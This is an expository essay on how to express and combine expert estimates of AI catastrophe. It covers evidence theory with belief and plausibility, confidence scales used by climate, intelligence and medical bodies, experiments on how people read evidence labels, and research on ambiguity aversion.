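Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. Without those answers, an analyst who has only a published p(doom) must guess what it means. An expert's 20% could mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], where the remaining 0.8 is ignorance, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], where it is evidence against the catastrophe. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable can multiply the first two numbers, C and N, by 0.3 and move the rest to ignorance,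 which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two independent experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. In the first case, neither has any evidence against it, so their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Evidence theory treats them like two witnesses who might be unreliable. Catastrophe is unsupported only if both are unreliable, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief is therefore 0.32, and since neither expert offers evidence against catastrophe, its Plausibility is 1.

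Now suppose the experts have no ignorance, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The weight on both pointing to catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both pointing to no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one points to catastrophe and the other doesn't. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to make 1, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. A rule by Ronald Yager counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. (The appendix to Lohn's brief has 0.003 instead of 0.03 in two of its sums, but the totals are right.)

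| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

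When one expert says 15% and another says 20%, their combined figure is 4.2%, which may seem strange because it is lower than both estimates. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates. But if both had started at 1% and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give about 81%. The triplets don't record the experts' starting probabilities.

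The results differ more as the number of experts grows. Suppose ten independent experts each assign 10% to catastrophe. If they assign the other 90% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of 65%. If they assign it to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about one in 3.5 billion.

AI experts are far from independent, since many have read the same papers. Lohn says that neither rule suits experts who are interpreting the same evidence, and recommends logarithmic pooling instead. With two experts, this means multiplying their matching numbers, taking the square root of each product and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the two experts at 30% reliability, pooling gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual triplets.

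Pooling goes badly wrong, however, when the triplets have zeros in different places. If one expert holds [0.15, 0.85, 0] and the other [0.2, 0, 0.8], the products for N and I are both zero, so pooling puts all the weight on catastrophe, even though the experts gave it only 15% and 20%. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.18 for the same pair.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated a well-known failure of Dempster's rule with two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and assigns the tumour a Belief of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Wang (2013) argues in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the problem lies in the theory's foundations, because the theory cannot consistently treat probabilities as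 a special case of Belief and also use Dempster's rule to combine distinct bodies of evidence.

There are many other rules for combining evidence, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* surveys a number of them. Lohn accepts that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. It is a serious problem for public statements because a speaker could choose the rule that gives the most or least frightening result, and few listeners would notice.

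### Comparison with a range of probabilities

A speaker could skip these rules and give a plain range of probabilities. For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the two ends of such a range, since the true chance of a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. The definitions suggest reading them as a range, but Shafer resists this, as *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013) notes. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when someone combines conflicting evidence. In his example, two experts give 15% and 20%, and Dempster's rule combines these into 4.2%, which is below both.

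The widest possible range, "between 0 and 1", is true of every event, so stating it is honest but uninformative. Someone who holds it also has trouble learning from experience. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem moves a starting probability of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. But the starting probability could be anything between 0 and 1, so the updated probability could be too, and the range does not shrink.

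Evidence theory avoids this problem. Someone who starts with complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], and receives evidence weighted [0.2, 0, 0.8] moves to [0.2, 0, 0.8] under Dempster's rule. This is an advantage, although somebody still has to decide that the evidence should have a weight of 0.2.

So little is known about AI catastrophe that a listener might not notice the advantage of reporting Belief and Plausibility. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], they are 0.1% and 99.7%, which most people would find no more informative than "between 0 and 1".

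A plain range can also express some things that Belief and Plausibility cannot. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives an example with three possible outcomes, where we know only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each outcome would need a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1/2, which requires assigning a weight of 1/2 to the other two outcomes jointly. The three pairs would then need a total weight of 1.5, but the weights must sum to 1.

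### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to establish the use of probability in AI, has criticised evidence theory for decades. Lohn quotes his remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in his next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for turning evidence into sound decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods challenge them.

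Pearl's central complaint is that Belief measures the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that they can prove it. Similarly, people who ask about AI catastrophe want to know whether it will happen. A low Belief could mean that it is unlikely, or only that nobody could prove it in advance.

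Acting on Belief can lead to absurd choices. In one of Pearl's stories, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to choose his guess, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. Yet Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he has won unless he knows what is in the sandwich. If he found out, his Belief would rise to 50%, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief could therefore pay for information that doesn't change the chance of winning.

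The gap between Belief and Plausibility can also disappear while people are still ignorant. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name another prisoner who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had no choice. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule makes both Belief and Plausibility exactly 1/2, which leaves no gap even though the jailer's way of choosing is still unknown. This is a problem for Lohn, who attributes the gap to ignorance. A narrow gap could give the public the false impression that experts have good information.

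Pearl also shows that evidence theory handles "if … then" knowledge badly, and much of what experts think about AI takes this form. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of mass deaths from AI was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, the overall chance would be at least 2%. But the usual way of encoding such rules in evidence theory multiplies the two figures, which gives a Belief of 0.2%.

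In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports that most researchers who responded to him agreed that Belief and Plausibility do not represent ignorance as a range of possible probabilities. All of them acknowledged problems with using the theory to guide decisions.

These objections weaken the calculations more than Lohn's two questions, because asking how strong the evidence is on each side requires no combination rule. Pearl even thinks people already talk this way. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in the claim. An expert who gives a p(doom) of 20% may likewise mean that there is some evidence for catastrophe, not that a good outcome is four times as likely.

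### How listeners might take the numbers

The numbers in a triplet are still guesses. Lohn says that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' views on the strength of the evidence as of their probability estimates. Experts have had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, so those estimates may be less accurate. But it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether the expert's claim is true.

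Reports of Belief also seem hard to score for accuracy. Scoring rules compare a probability with what happened, whereas Belief measures how well the evidence justifies a claim. Someone who reported a Belief of 0.1% before a catastrophe might still have described the evidence available at the time correctly.

Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger policies. He counts this in favour of the method, but it depends on listeners understanding that a high Plausibility is not a high probability. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7%, and no catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.9%. A headline that gave only the 99.7% would be correct in Lohn's terms but would probably terrify people. Headline writers dropped "greater than" from Hubinger's estimate, so they could easily drop the second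 figure here. Reporting only the Belief, 0.1%, could mislead people into thinking the danger is negligible.

No published experiment appears to have tested how lay readers understand these figures, for AI or any other hazard. The nearest studies asked people to produce such numbers. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, found that people could learn to use them in an imaginary legal case, though with limits. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, then trained 66 graduate students and gave them a murder case with seven suspects. The students judged 18 pieces of evidence one at a time, then judged some of the pieces in pairs and threes. They divided a total weight of 1 among sets of suspects, and could leave some of it on all seven to show that the evidence did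 not distinguish among them.

The students used that option in 91% of their answers about single pieces of evidence and pairs, leaving some weight undecided among all seven suspects. This undecided weight averaged 0.53 after one piece of evidence, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. The students differed in how they handled conflicting evidence. Of 524 answers, 297 were closer to the prediction of Dempster's rule and 121 were closer to that of Yager's. Only 25 students followed a consistent pattern. Seventeen of them kept their confidence in the evidence, much as under Dempster's rule, and eight became more undecided, as under Yager's.

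This is good evidence that people find it natural to state ignorance separately once they have had some training. The training made a large difference. In Curley's experiment, which used better training materials, 95% of answers about single items put weight only where the evidence allowed, compared with 59% in Curley and Golden's. People reading a news story about AI get no training. Curley also cautions that his results may not apply when people contradict each other about the same event or interpret the same evidence differently, as they do in much of the argument about AI catastrophe.

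Professionals may find Plausibility more natural than probability. Srivastava and Shafer (2008) think it better matches auditors' own idea of risk, since it measures how far the evidence fails to rule out an error in a company's accounts. But auditors' answers depend on how the question is asked. Fukukawa and Mock (2011), in *Audit risk assessments using belief versus probability*, found that auditors assessed risk differently when they had to state beliefs instead of probabilities. Mock and Fukukawa (2016), in *Auditors' Risk Assessments*, found the same among American auditors, who also rated the risk higher when the statement they were checking was worded negatively. Lohn's two questions ask about a catastrophe happening and about it not happening, so their wording could affect experts' answers too.

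## Telling strength of evidence apart from likelihood

Climate scientists, doctors and intelligence analysts have long told readers how good their evidence is as well as what they conclude from it. They use short phrases such as "low confidence", which, unlike Belief and Plausibility, need no arithmetic. A speaker who cannot defend a probability of AI catastrophe could use these phrases too, but only if the public understands them as the professionals do.

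### Two judgements that vary separately

Likelihood is how probable someone judges an outcome to be. Strength of evidence is how much good evidence the judgement rests on. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* calls strength of evidence "confidence" and uses examples from cards, medicine and the law to show that it can vary independently of likelihood. The table adapts some of these examples.

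| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | A card from a shuffled deck will not be an ace (12 chances in 13) | A defendant is guilty, according to a juror who has heard only gossip |
| **Unlikely** | A patient has a rare disease, although a long series of tests found no sign of it | A patient has a rare disease, according to a doctor who has done no tests and knows only that few people get it |

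The same likelihood can also rest on very different evidence. In Lohn's example, two experts both arrive at 25%, but one of them knows almost nothing. A day's reading could easily change that expert's estimate, but probably not the other's.

Some decisions require both a high likelihood and strong evidence. Jurors, for example, should not convict a defendant merely because guilt seems likely. They also need concrete evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard to governments that restrict AI.

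Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" is still too vague, and divide it into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior beliefs. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how far apart plausible estimates are. The third is responsiveness, or how much new information could change the estimate.

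The quality of the evidence behind an estimate, the range of reasonable opinion about it, and how much new information could change it can vary separately. Climate scientists base their forecasts on detailed simulations, but different models still give a wide range of results. A person with strong prior beliefs may have hardly any evidence and still think that only one answer is reasonable. Someone who is 99.99% sure of an AI catastrophe leaves almost no room for other opinions, but that does not show how good their evidence is. How much new information could change an estimate matters most to a government that is deciding whether to wait. If a year of research could move an estimate from 10% to either 1% or 50%, the research is worth a lot.

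### How professionals word their ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It bases its level of confidence on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. US intelligence agencies also have two scales. In medicine, many reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence for an estimate, such as the number of infections a treatment prevents.

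| System | Strength of evidence | Likelihood or size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Confidence: very low, low, medium, high, very high | "Likely" is 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% |
| US intelligence | Confidence: low, moderate, high | "Likely" is 55–80%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "very unlikely" 5–20% |
| GRADE | Certainty, formerly "quality": very low, low, moderate, high | A measured effect, usually in numbers |

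The IPCC and American intelligence analysts define likelihood words differently. A 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An 11% chance that AI kills everyone, which would fit Hubinger's "greater than 10%", is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Either term would be correct by definition but would sound like a dismissal. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, warn that the language of uncertainty can cause confusion.

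The GRADE system is useful for assessing evidence about AI risk because it requires reviewers to explain their doubts. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) lists the main reasons for lowering a rating. The studies may be biased, inconsistent with one another or too small, or some may be unpublished. The evidence may also be "indirect", meaning it concerns different people or a different outcome from the ones that matter. Most evidence about AI catastrophe is indirect, because researchers can test only existing systems and the worry is mainly about more capable ones.

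The risk researcher Terje Aven proposes attaching a rating of "strength of knowledge" to any probability. In the criteria he published with Roger Flage in 2009, knowledge is weak if the analysts' assumptions greatly simplify the problem, if reliable data are missing, if experts disagree, or if nobody understands the phenomenon well. At least the last three apply to AI catastrophe.

Careful analysts with little data have to rate their knowledge as weak, yet their assessment may be better than one based on plentiful data whose assumptions are hidden. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that the rating is meant to help decision-makers choose, for example, whether to collect more data before acting. AI researchers often leave out even simpler information about uncertainty. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness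 in AI hiring tools, they found that 75% of the time the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary.

A stated level of confidence can easily turn out to be another probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to release, and separates the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A developer could have more confidence in the claim that the chance of damage above some amount is at most a few per cent than in the stronger claim that a system poses no risk of cyberattacks. The paper illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is "95% confident" because such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. But that 95% is just the chance of sun on days when the forecaster predicts it.

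Confidence in this numerical sense also falls quickly as an argument gets longer. For one small part of a safety argument, made up of seven independent components, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They expect this to be very hard to achieve for components that involve judgements about the future.

### "Likely, with low confidence"

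Someone can consistently call something likely and have low confidence in that judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a case from 2007, when the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. "So I can only give this to you with low confidence," he recalls saying. Bush decided not to attack because his policy required an imminent threat and the evidence was too weak to justify a strike, and he could reach that decision without thinking that Hayden was probably wrong.

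Four years earlier, Bush's administration had justified invading Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thinks the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask how confident they were. Their reports did not make clear how much the conclusion depended on what they already believed about Saddam.

Official rules discourage combining the two judgements. The standards for US intelligence reports forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's 2010 guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings held with high confidence. An assessment of AI catastrophe that followed the IPCC's practice would probably report low or very low confidence and give no likelihood.

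The rules address a real problem, since readers can confuse confidence with probability. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 70% chance. With high confidence, the analyst might consider anything from 65% to 75% reasonable, and with low confidence, anything from 45% to 95%. The confidence level should change the width of the range, not its middle. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) tested whether readers understand this in two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. The confidence term moved the middle of readers' ranges more than it changed the width, and the professional analysts also confused probability with confidence.

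Many participants also had trouble with the likelihood words. Irwin and Mandel asked them for a best estimate, a lower limit and an upper limit of the probability meant by "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the other participants gave numbers that contradicted one another.

Printing definitions beside the text does not seem to solve the problem. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave participants reports on three overseas military operations and asked them to estimate probabilities and say whether they would approve or delay each one. A key showing the numerical meaning of each likelihood phrase helped them understand those phrases but not the confidence levels, even when the key's ranges widened as confidence fell. In an experiment with 510 people, telling participants why the analyst was uncertain made their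 approval of the operations match the confidence level more closely.

People can make these distinctions in other settings. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals took account of all three parts of confidence when judging risky decisions, and that untrained people recruited online could tell the parts apart when making political forecasts. But those participants worked with the three parts separately, whereas a member of the public who reads "low confidence" in a news story has to work out what it means.

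It is sometimes reasonable to read "likely, low confidence" as less likely than "likely, high confidence". Someone with good reasons to put the chance of an event at 5% should move a long way towards an analyst's estimate of 70% if the evidence behind it is strong, and less far if it is weak. But this is a weak reason to ignore warnings about AI, because most listeners have no well-founded estimate of their own. And if the speaker has already lowered the estimate because the evidence is weak, a listener who lowers it again counts the same weakness twice.

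Mistaking weak evidence for low likelihood matters more when the stated probability is small. If a speaker puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and has little evidence, the true figure might be slightly lower or much higher. A listener who makes this mistake will conclude that the figure is below 1% and overlook the possibility that most needs attention, which is that it is much higher.

### Trials of evidence labels

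A speaker can also drop likelihood words and rate the evidence instead. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised trials with 2,140 American adults in autumn 2020. Participants saw an infographic in which eye protection reduced the chance of catching or spreading COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. The researchers chose eye protection because Americans were already arguing about masks and distancing, and might have judged evidence about them by their existing views.

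In the first trial, 949 people saw the infographic with a label that rated the evidence either "low" or "high". Half of the labels said "quality" and half said "certainty", but the choice of word made no difference to trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions. The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a group who saw no rating. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy the information was, how effective they thought eye protection was and how likely they were to wear it in busy public places.

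| Trial and average rating | "Low" | No label | "High" | Effect size, low and high | Effect size, low and no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: trust | 4.11 | – | 4.74 | 0.39 | – |
| First: effectiveness | 4.16 | – | 4.64 | 0.27 | – |
| First: intention to wear | 3.47 | – | 3.85 | 0.18 | – |
| Second: trust | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Second: effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
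| Second: intention to wear | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect sizes are Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the "low" label had a small to moderate effect on trust and a somewhat smaller one on perceived effectiveness. Its effect on intentions appeared only in the first trial.

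People who saw no label did not differ significantly from those who saw "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat information as if good evidence supports it unless told otherwise. This slightly overstates the result, because the averages without a label were about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The researchers also suggest that people may instead assume the evidence is middling, and react more strongly to hearing that it is bad than to hearing that it is good. In either case, if someone gives a p(doom) without saying how strong the evidence is, people will probably overrate that evidence.

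Subtler wording has much less effect. Büchter and colleagues gave about 1,600 Germans one of eight summaries each of research on an invented tinnitus drug, Oroxil. Some read that studies "show" it can reduce tinnitus, and others that studies "indicate" it may. Several versions added reasons for doubt, such as small studies, unpublished results or participants unlike most patients. With "show", 15% of readers thought the benefit was proven, compared with 11% for "indicate" and 10% for "indicate" with a call for more research. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

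Even a list of three problems had little effect. Of the readers who saw it, 37% called the benefit unclear, compared with 29% of those who saw two problems, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of readers who saw only one. Intentions to take the drug hardly changed.

Büchter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the public does not distinguish the quality of the evidence from how well a treatment works. The numbers in the summaries may also have influenced readers more than the doubts, which came at the end. The researchers suggest that writers put the statement about evidence first and, when the evidence is poor, consider leaving out the estimated effect and calling it unclear. For AI, this would support saying "nobody knows" instead of giving a number followed by reservations.

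The results may differ because readers in the American trials saw a label rating the evidence, while the German readers had to infer its quality from a verb or from a remark about small studies, and many apparently did not.

Plain wording can help readers understand how sure to be. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19, analysing answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. The correct conclusion was that the evidence was mixed and left people "more unsure than sure" about the benefit. Among participants who saw no margin of error, 21% of Americans gave this answer when the summary had no statement about the strength of evidence, 33% when it used GRADE's standard wording and 37% when it used plain language. The Norwegian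 figures were 43%, 42% and 53%, differences that could have been due to chance.

Plain language also raised the share of Americans who agreed that not enough was known to be sure, from 67% to 89%. It made no difference in Norway, where 81% agreed without it. Adding a margin of error undid much of the improvement plain language had made in people's understanding of how sure to be about the effect of glasses. Correct answers fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, as more people concluded that the evidence left them very unsure. Most people who saw the margin misunderstood it, so adding a range to a statement about weak evidence may not make it clearer.

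### Weak evidence of a danger

The American, German and Norwegian trials mainly concerned things that might help people. It is sensible to expect less from a treatment when the evidence for it is weak, but weak evidence about a hazard may mean only that nobody has been able to study the danger properly. If people discount both in the same way, a speaker who admits that the evidence on AI catastrophe is weak will make the danger seem smaller. People might instead find a poorly understood danger more frightening, so the results for eye protection do not show whether labelling the evidence on a hazard as weak would make people more or less worried about it.

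Holst and colleagues also asked about harm from wearing glasses. Only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians understood how uncertain the evidence on harm was, and neither plain language nor GRADE's wording clearly improved their understanding. The wording also had no detectable effect on how likely people thought harm was. But this is a weak test of how people would react to a serious danger, because glasses are familiar and harmless.

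*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison. In three studies, 6,489 people in Britain read an estimate of how many people died out of every 100 who tested positive for COVID-19. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed or data were lacking. In the first study, both statements reduced trust in the figure and willingness to use it in decisions.

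Another group read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low". In the second study, this reduced trust. In the third, this group's trust did not differ significantly from that of people who read that the quality was low. A speaker who cannot rate the evidence may therefore lose about as much trust as one who rates it poor.

The studies did not measure whether people thought COVID-19 was more or less deadly after reading about the weak evidence. A person who distrusts a death rate of 8% might believe the true rate is 2% or 20%. Similarly, a listener who stops trusting a 10% estimate for AI catastrophe has not necessarily become less worried.

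Research on how to report evidence about hazards is scarce. *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile*, a review with focus groups, found seven studies of ways to communicate the quality of evidence, but no high-quality studies of how to do this for risk assessments. It also found no earlier experiments on communicating the results of risk assessments to the general public.

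The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses hazards in food, recognises eight ways of expressing uncertainty. One is to declare an assessment "inconclusive", which is the closest of the eight to saying "nobody knows". In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) looked for research to support the agency's advice to its communicators, but the papers they selected did not cover inconclusive assessments.

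### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and more than 100 other experts discuss "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could lead to an AI catastrophe, but need not. They write that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also write that experts disagree about how likely it is.

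Bengio and his colleagues give no probability of their own for loss of control and do not use a fixed confidence scale like the IPCC's, so readers have to judge for themselves how strong the evidence is for each statement. Tests support some of the findings about existing systems, while any forecast of loss of control rests on much weaker evidence. A reader who misses this difference could take the finding about the systems of early 2026 as reassurance about later ones. Separate confidence ratings for the finding and the forecast would make that mistake less likely, especially if a plain sentence explained why the forecast's rating was so low.

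## Ambiguity aversion in choices

A listener who understands that nobody can put odds on an AI catastrophe still has to make choices, such as whether to support a treaty to slow AI development. Economists and psychologists have studied choices under this kind of ignorance since 1961, mostly by offering people small bets. Their best-known finding is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In experiments, this preference depends on whether people stand to win or lose, how likely the outcome is, and who else might know the odds, so telling people that the dangers of a technology are unknown may not reliably make them warier of it.

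### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no set of probabilities can explain. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random. In the version on EconPort, a website for teaching economics, a winning bet pays $100 and a losing one pays nothing. The player chooses between bets A and B, and also between bets C and D.

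| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A and D, the bets with known chances. Each choice seems sensible by itself. But since the prizes are equal, anyone who prefers A to B must think red more likely than black:

P(red) > P(black)

Preferring D to C implies:

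P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

The chance of yellow cancels from both sides of the inequality, leaving P(black) > P(red), the opposite of what the choice of A implied. If a player guesses that 20 of the 60 non-red balls are black and 40 are yellow, A is better than B because there are 30 red balls. But C would then win on 70 balls and D on only 60, so the same player ought to choose C.

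Bets C and D are bets A and B with a prize for yellow added to each. Under Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which Ellsberg was criticising, adding the same prize to both options should not change which one is better. But people do not seem to make these choices by mistake. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) cites a 1974 study in which 80% of people still avoided the unknown odds after hearing about the paradox.

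*Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) describes a simpler version with two boxes. One contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer the 50–50 box whichever colour they bet on. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose the colour. If a share p of the balls in the unknown box are red, the chance of winning is then ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. This is a good argument against paying extra for the 50–50 box, but it doesn't help with an AI catastrophe, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether the catastrophe would harm or benefit them.

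### Weighing the worst and best cases

One simple rule for acting on a range of probabilities, based on a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of what a bet is worth at the worst and the best probability in the range:

Value = w × (average payoff at the worst probability) + (1 − w) × (average payoff at the best probability)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w means a more pessimistic person. With w = 0.6, bet B on Ellsberg's urn is worth 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $66.67 = $26.67, less than the $33.33 for A. Bet C is worth 0.6 × $33.33 + 0.4 × $100 = $60, less than the $66.67 for D. The rule therefore gives the usual choices, A and D. At w = 0.5 the player has no preference in either pair, and below 0.5 the player prefers B and C.

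For a loss, the worst probability is the highest one. Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner $10,000, and the chance of one this year is between 1% and 9%. The average loss is then between $100 and $900. A pessimistic homeowner, who puts a weight of w = 0.6 on the worst case, treats it as 0.6 × $900 + 0.4 × $100 = $580, as if the chance were 5.8%. If they knew the chance was 5%, the figure would be $500, so ambiguity adds $80 to what they would pay for full insurance. An optimist with w = 0.4 would pay only $420. The pessimist's behavior fits Ellsberg's observation that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, even though they don't expect it.

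If the chance of AI catastrophe is assumed, for illustration, to lie between 0.1% and 20%, the rule tells the pessimist to act as if it were 12% and the optimist as if it were 8%. Both figures come almost entirely from the upper limit. Lowering that limit to 5% would reduce the pessimist's figure to 3%, while lowering the bottom of the range to zero would change almost nothing. People who decide this way mainly need to know how high the chance could be, and a speaker with no method for estimating that cannot tell them. If the speaker says only that the chance is somewhere from 0% to 100%, the pessimist has to act as if it were 60%, which few people would accept as advice.

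### Gains, losses and unlikely outcomes

Ellsberg's urn offers only gains, at fairly good odds, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a loss, and most experts who give a probability think it unlikely. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) describes a fourfold pattern in earlier experiments. People tended to avoid unknown odds when the bet involved a likely gain or an unlikely loss, and to prefer them when it involved an unlikely gain or a likely loss. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports the same pattern in two experiments with bets on stock market indices.

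Few earlier studies had covered all four cases, and none had used the same payments and procedure throughout, so Kocher and colleagues tested all four in the same way on 501 people. Everyone received €20, which people in the loss conditions could lose, and picked a colour before learning what it was for. They then chose between two bags of 100 chips. One had a known number of winning or losing chips. In the other, the winning or losing chips were those of the colour the person had picked, and even the experimenters did not know how many there were. The second bag held up to two colours when the chance of winning or losing was meant to be 50%, and up to ten when it was meant to be 10%.

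Each person then made nine more choices, in which the known chance rose step by step. Kocher and colleagues counted people as neutral if they switched bags at the point where someone indifferent to ambiguity would.

| Bet | People | Chose the unknown bag | Neutral | Chose the unknown bag, among people who were not neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 72 | 39% | 63% | 15% of 26 |
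| 50% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 48% | 78% | 65% of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 71 | 58% | 70% | 71% of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 63% | 67% | 28% of 25 |

Across all participants, only the likely gain produced ambiguity aversion, and the aversion was weak. The median person considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance of winning. When Kocher and colleagues pooled all four conditions, choices between the bags did not differ significantly from an even split.

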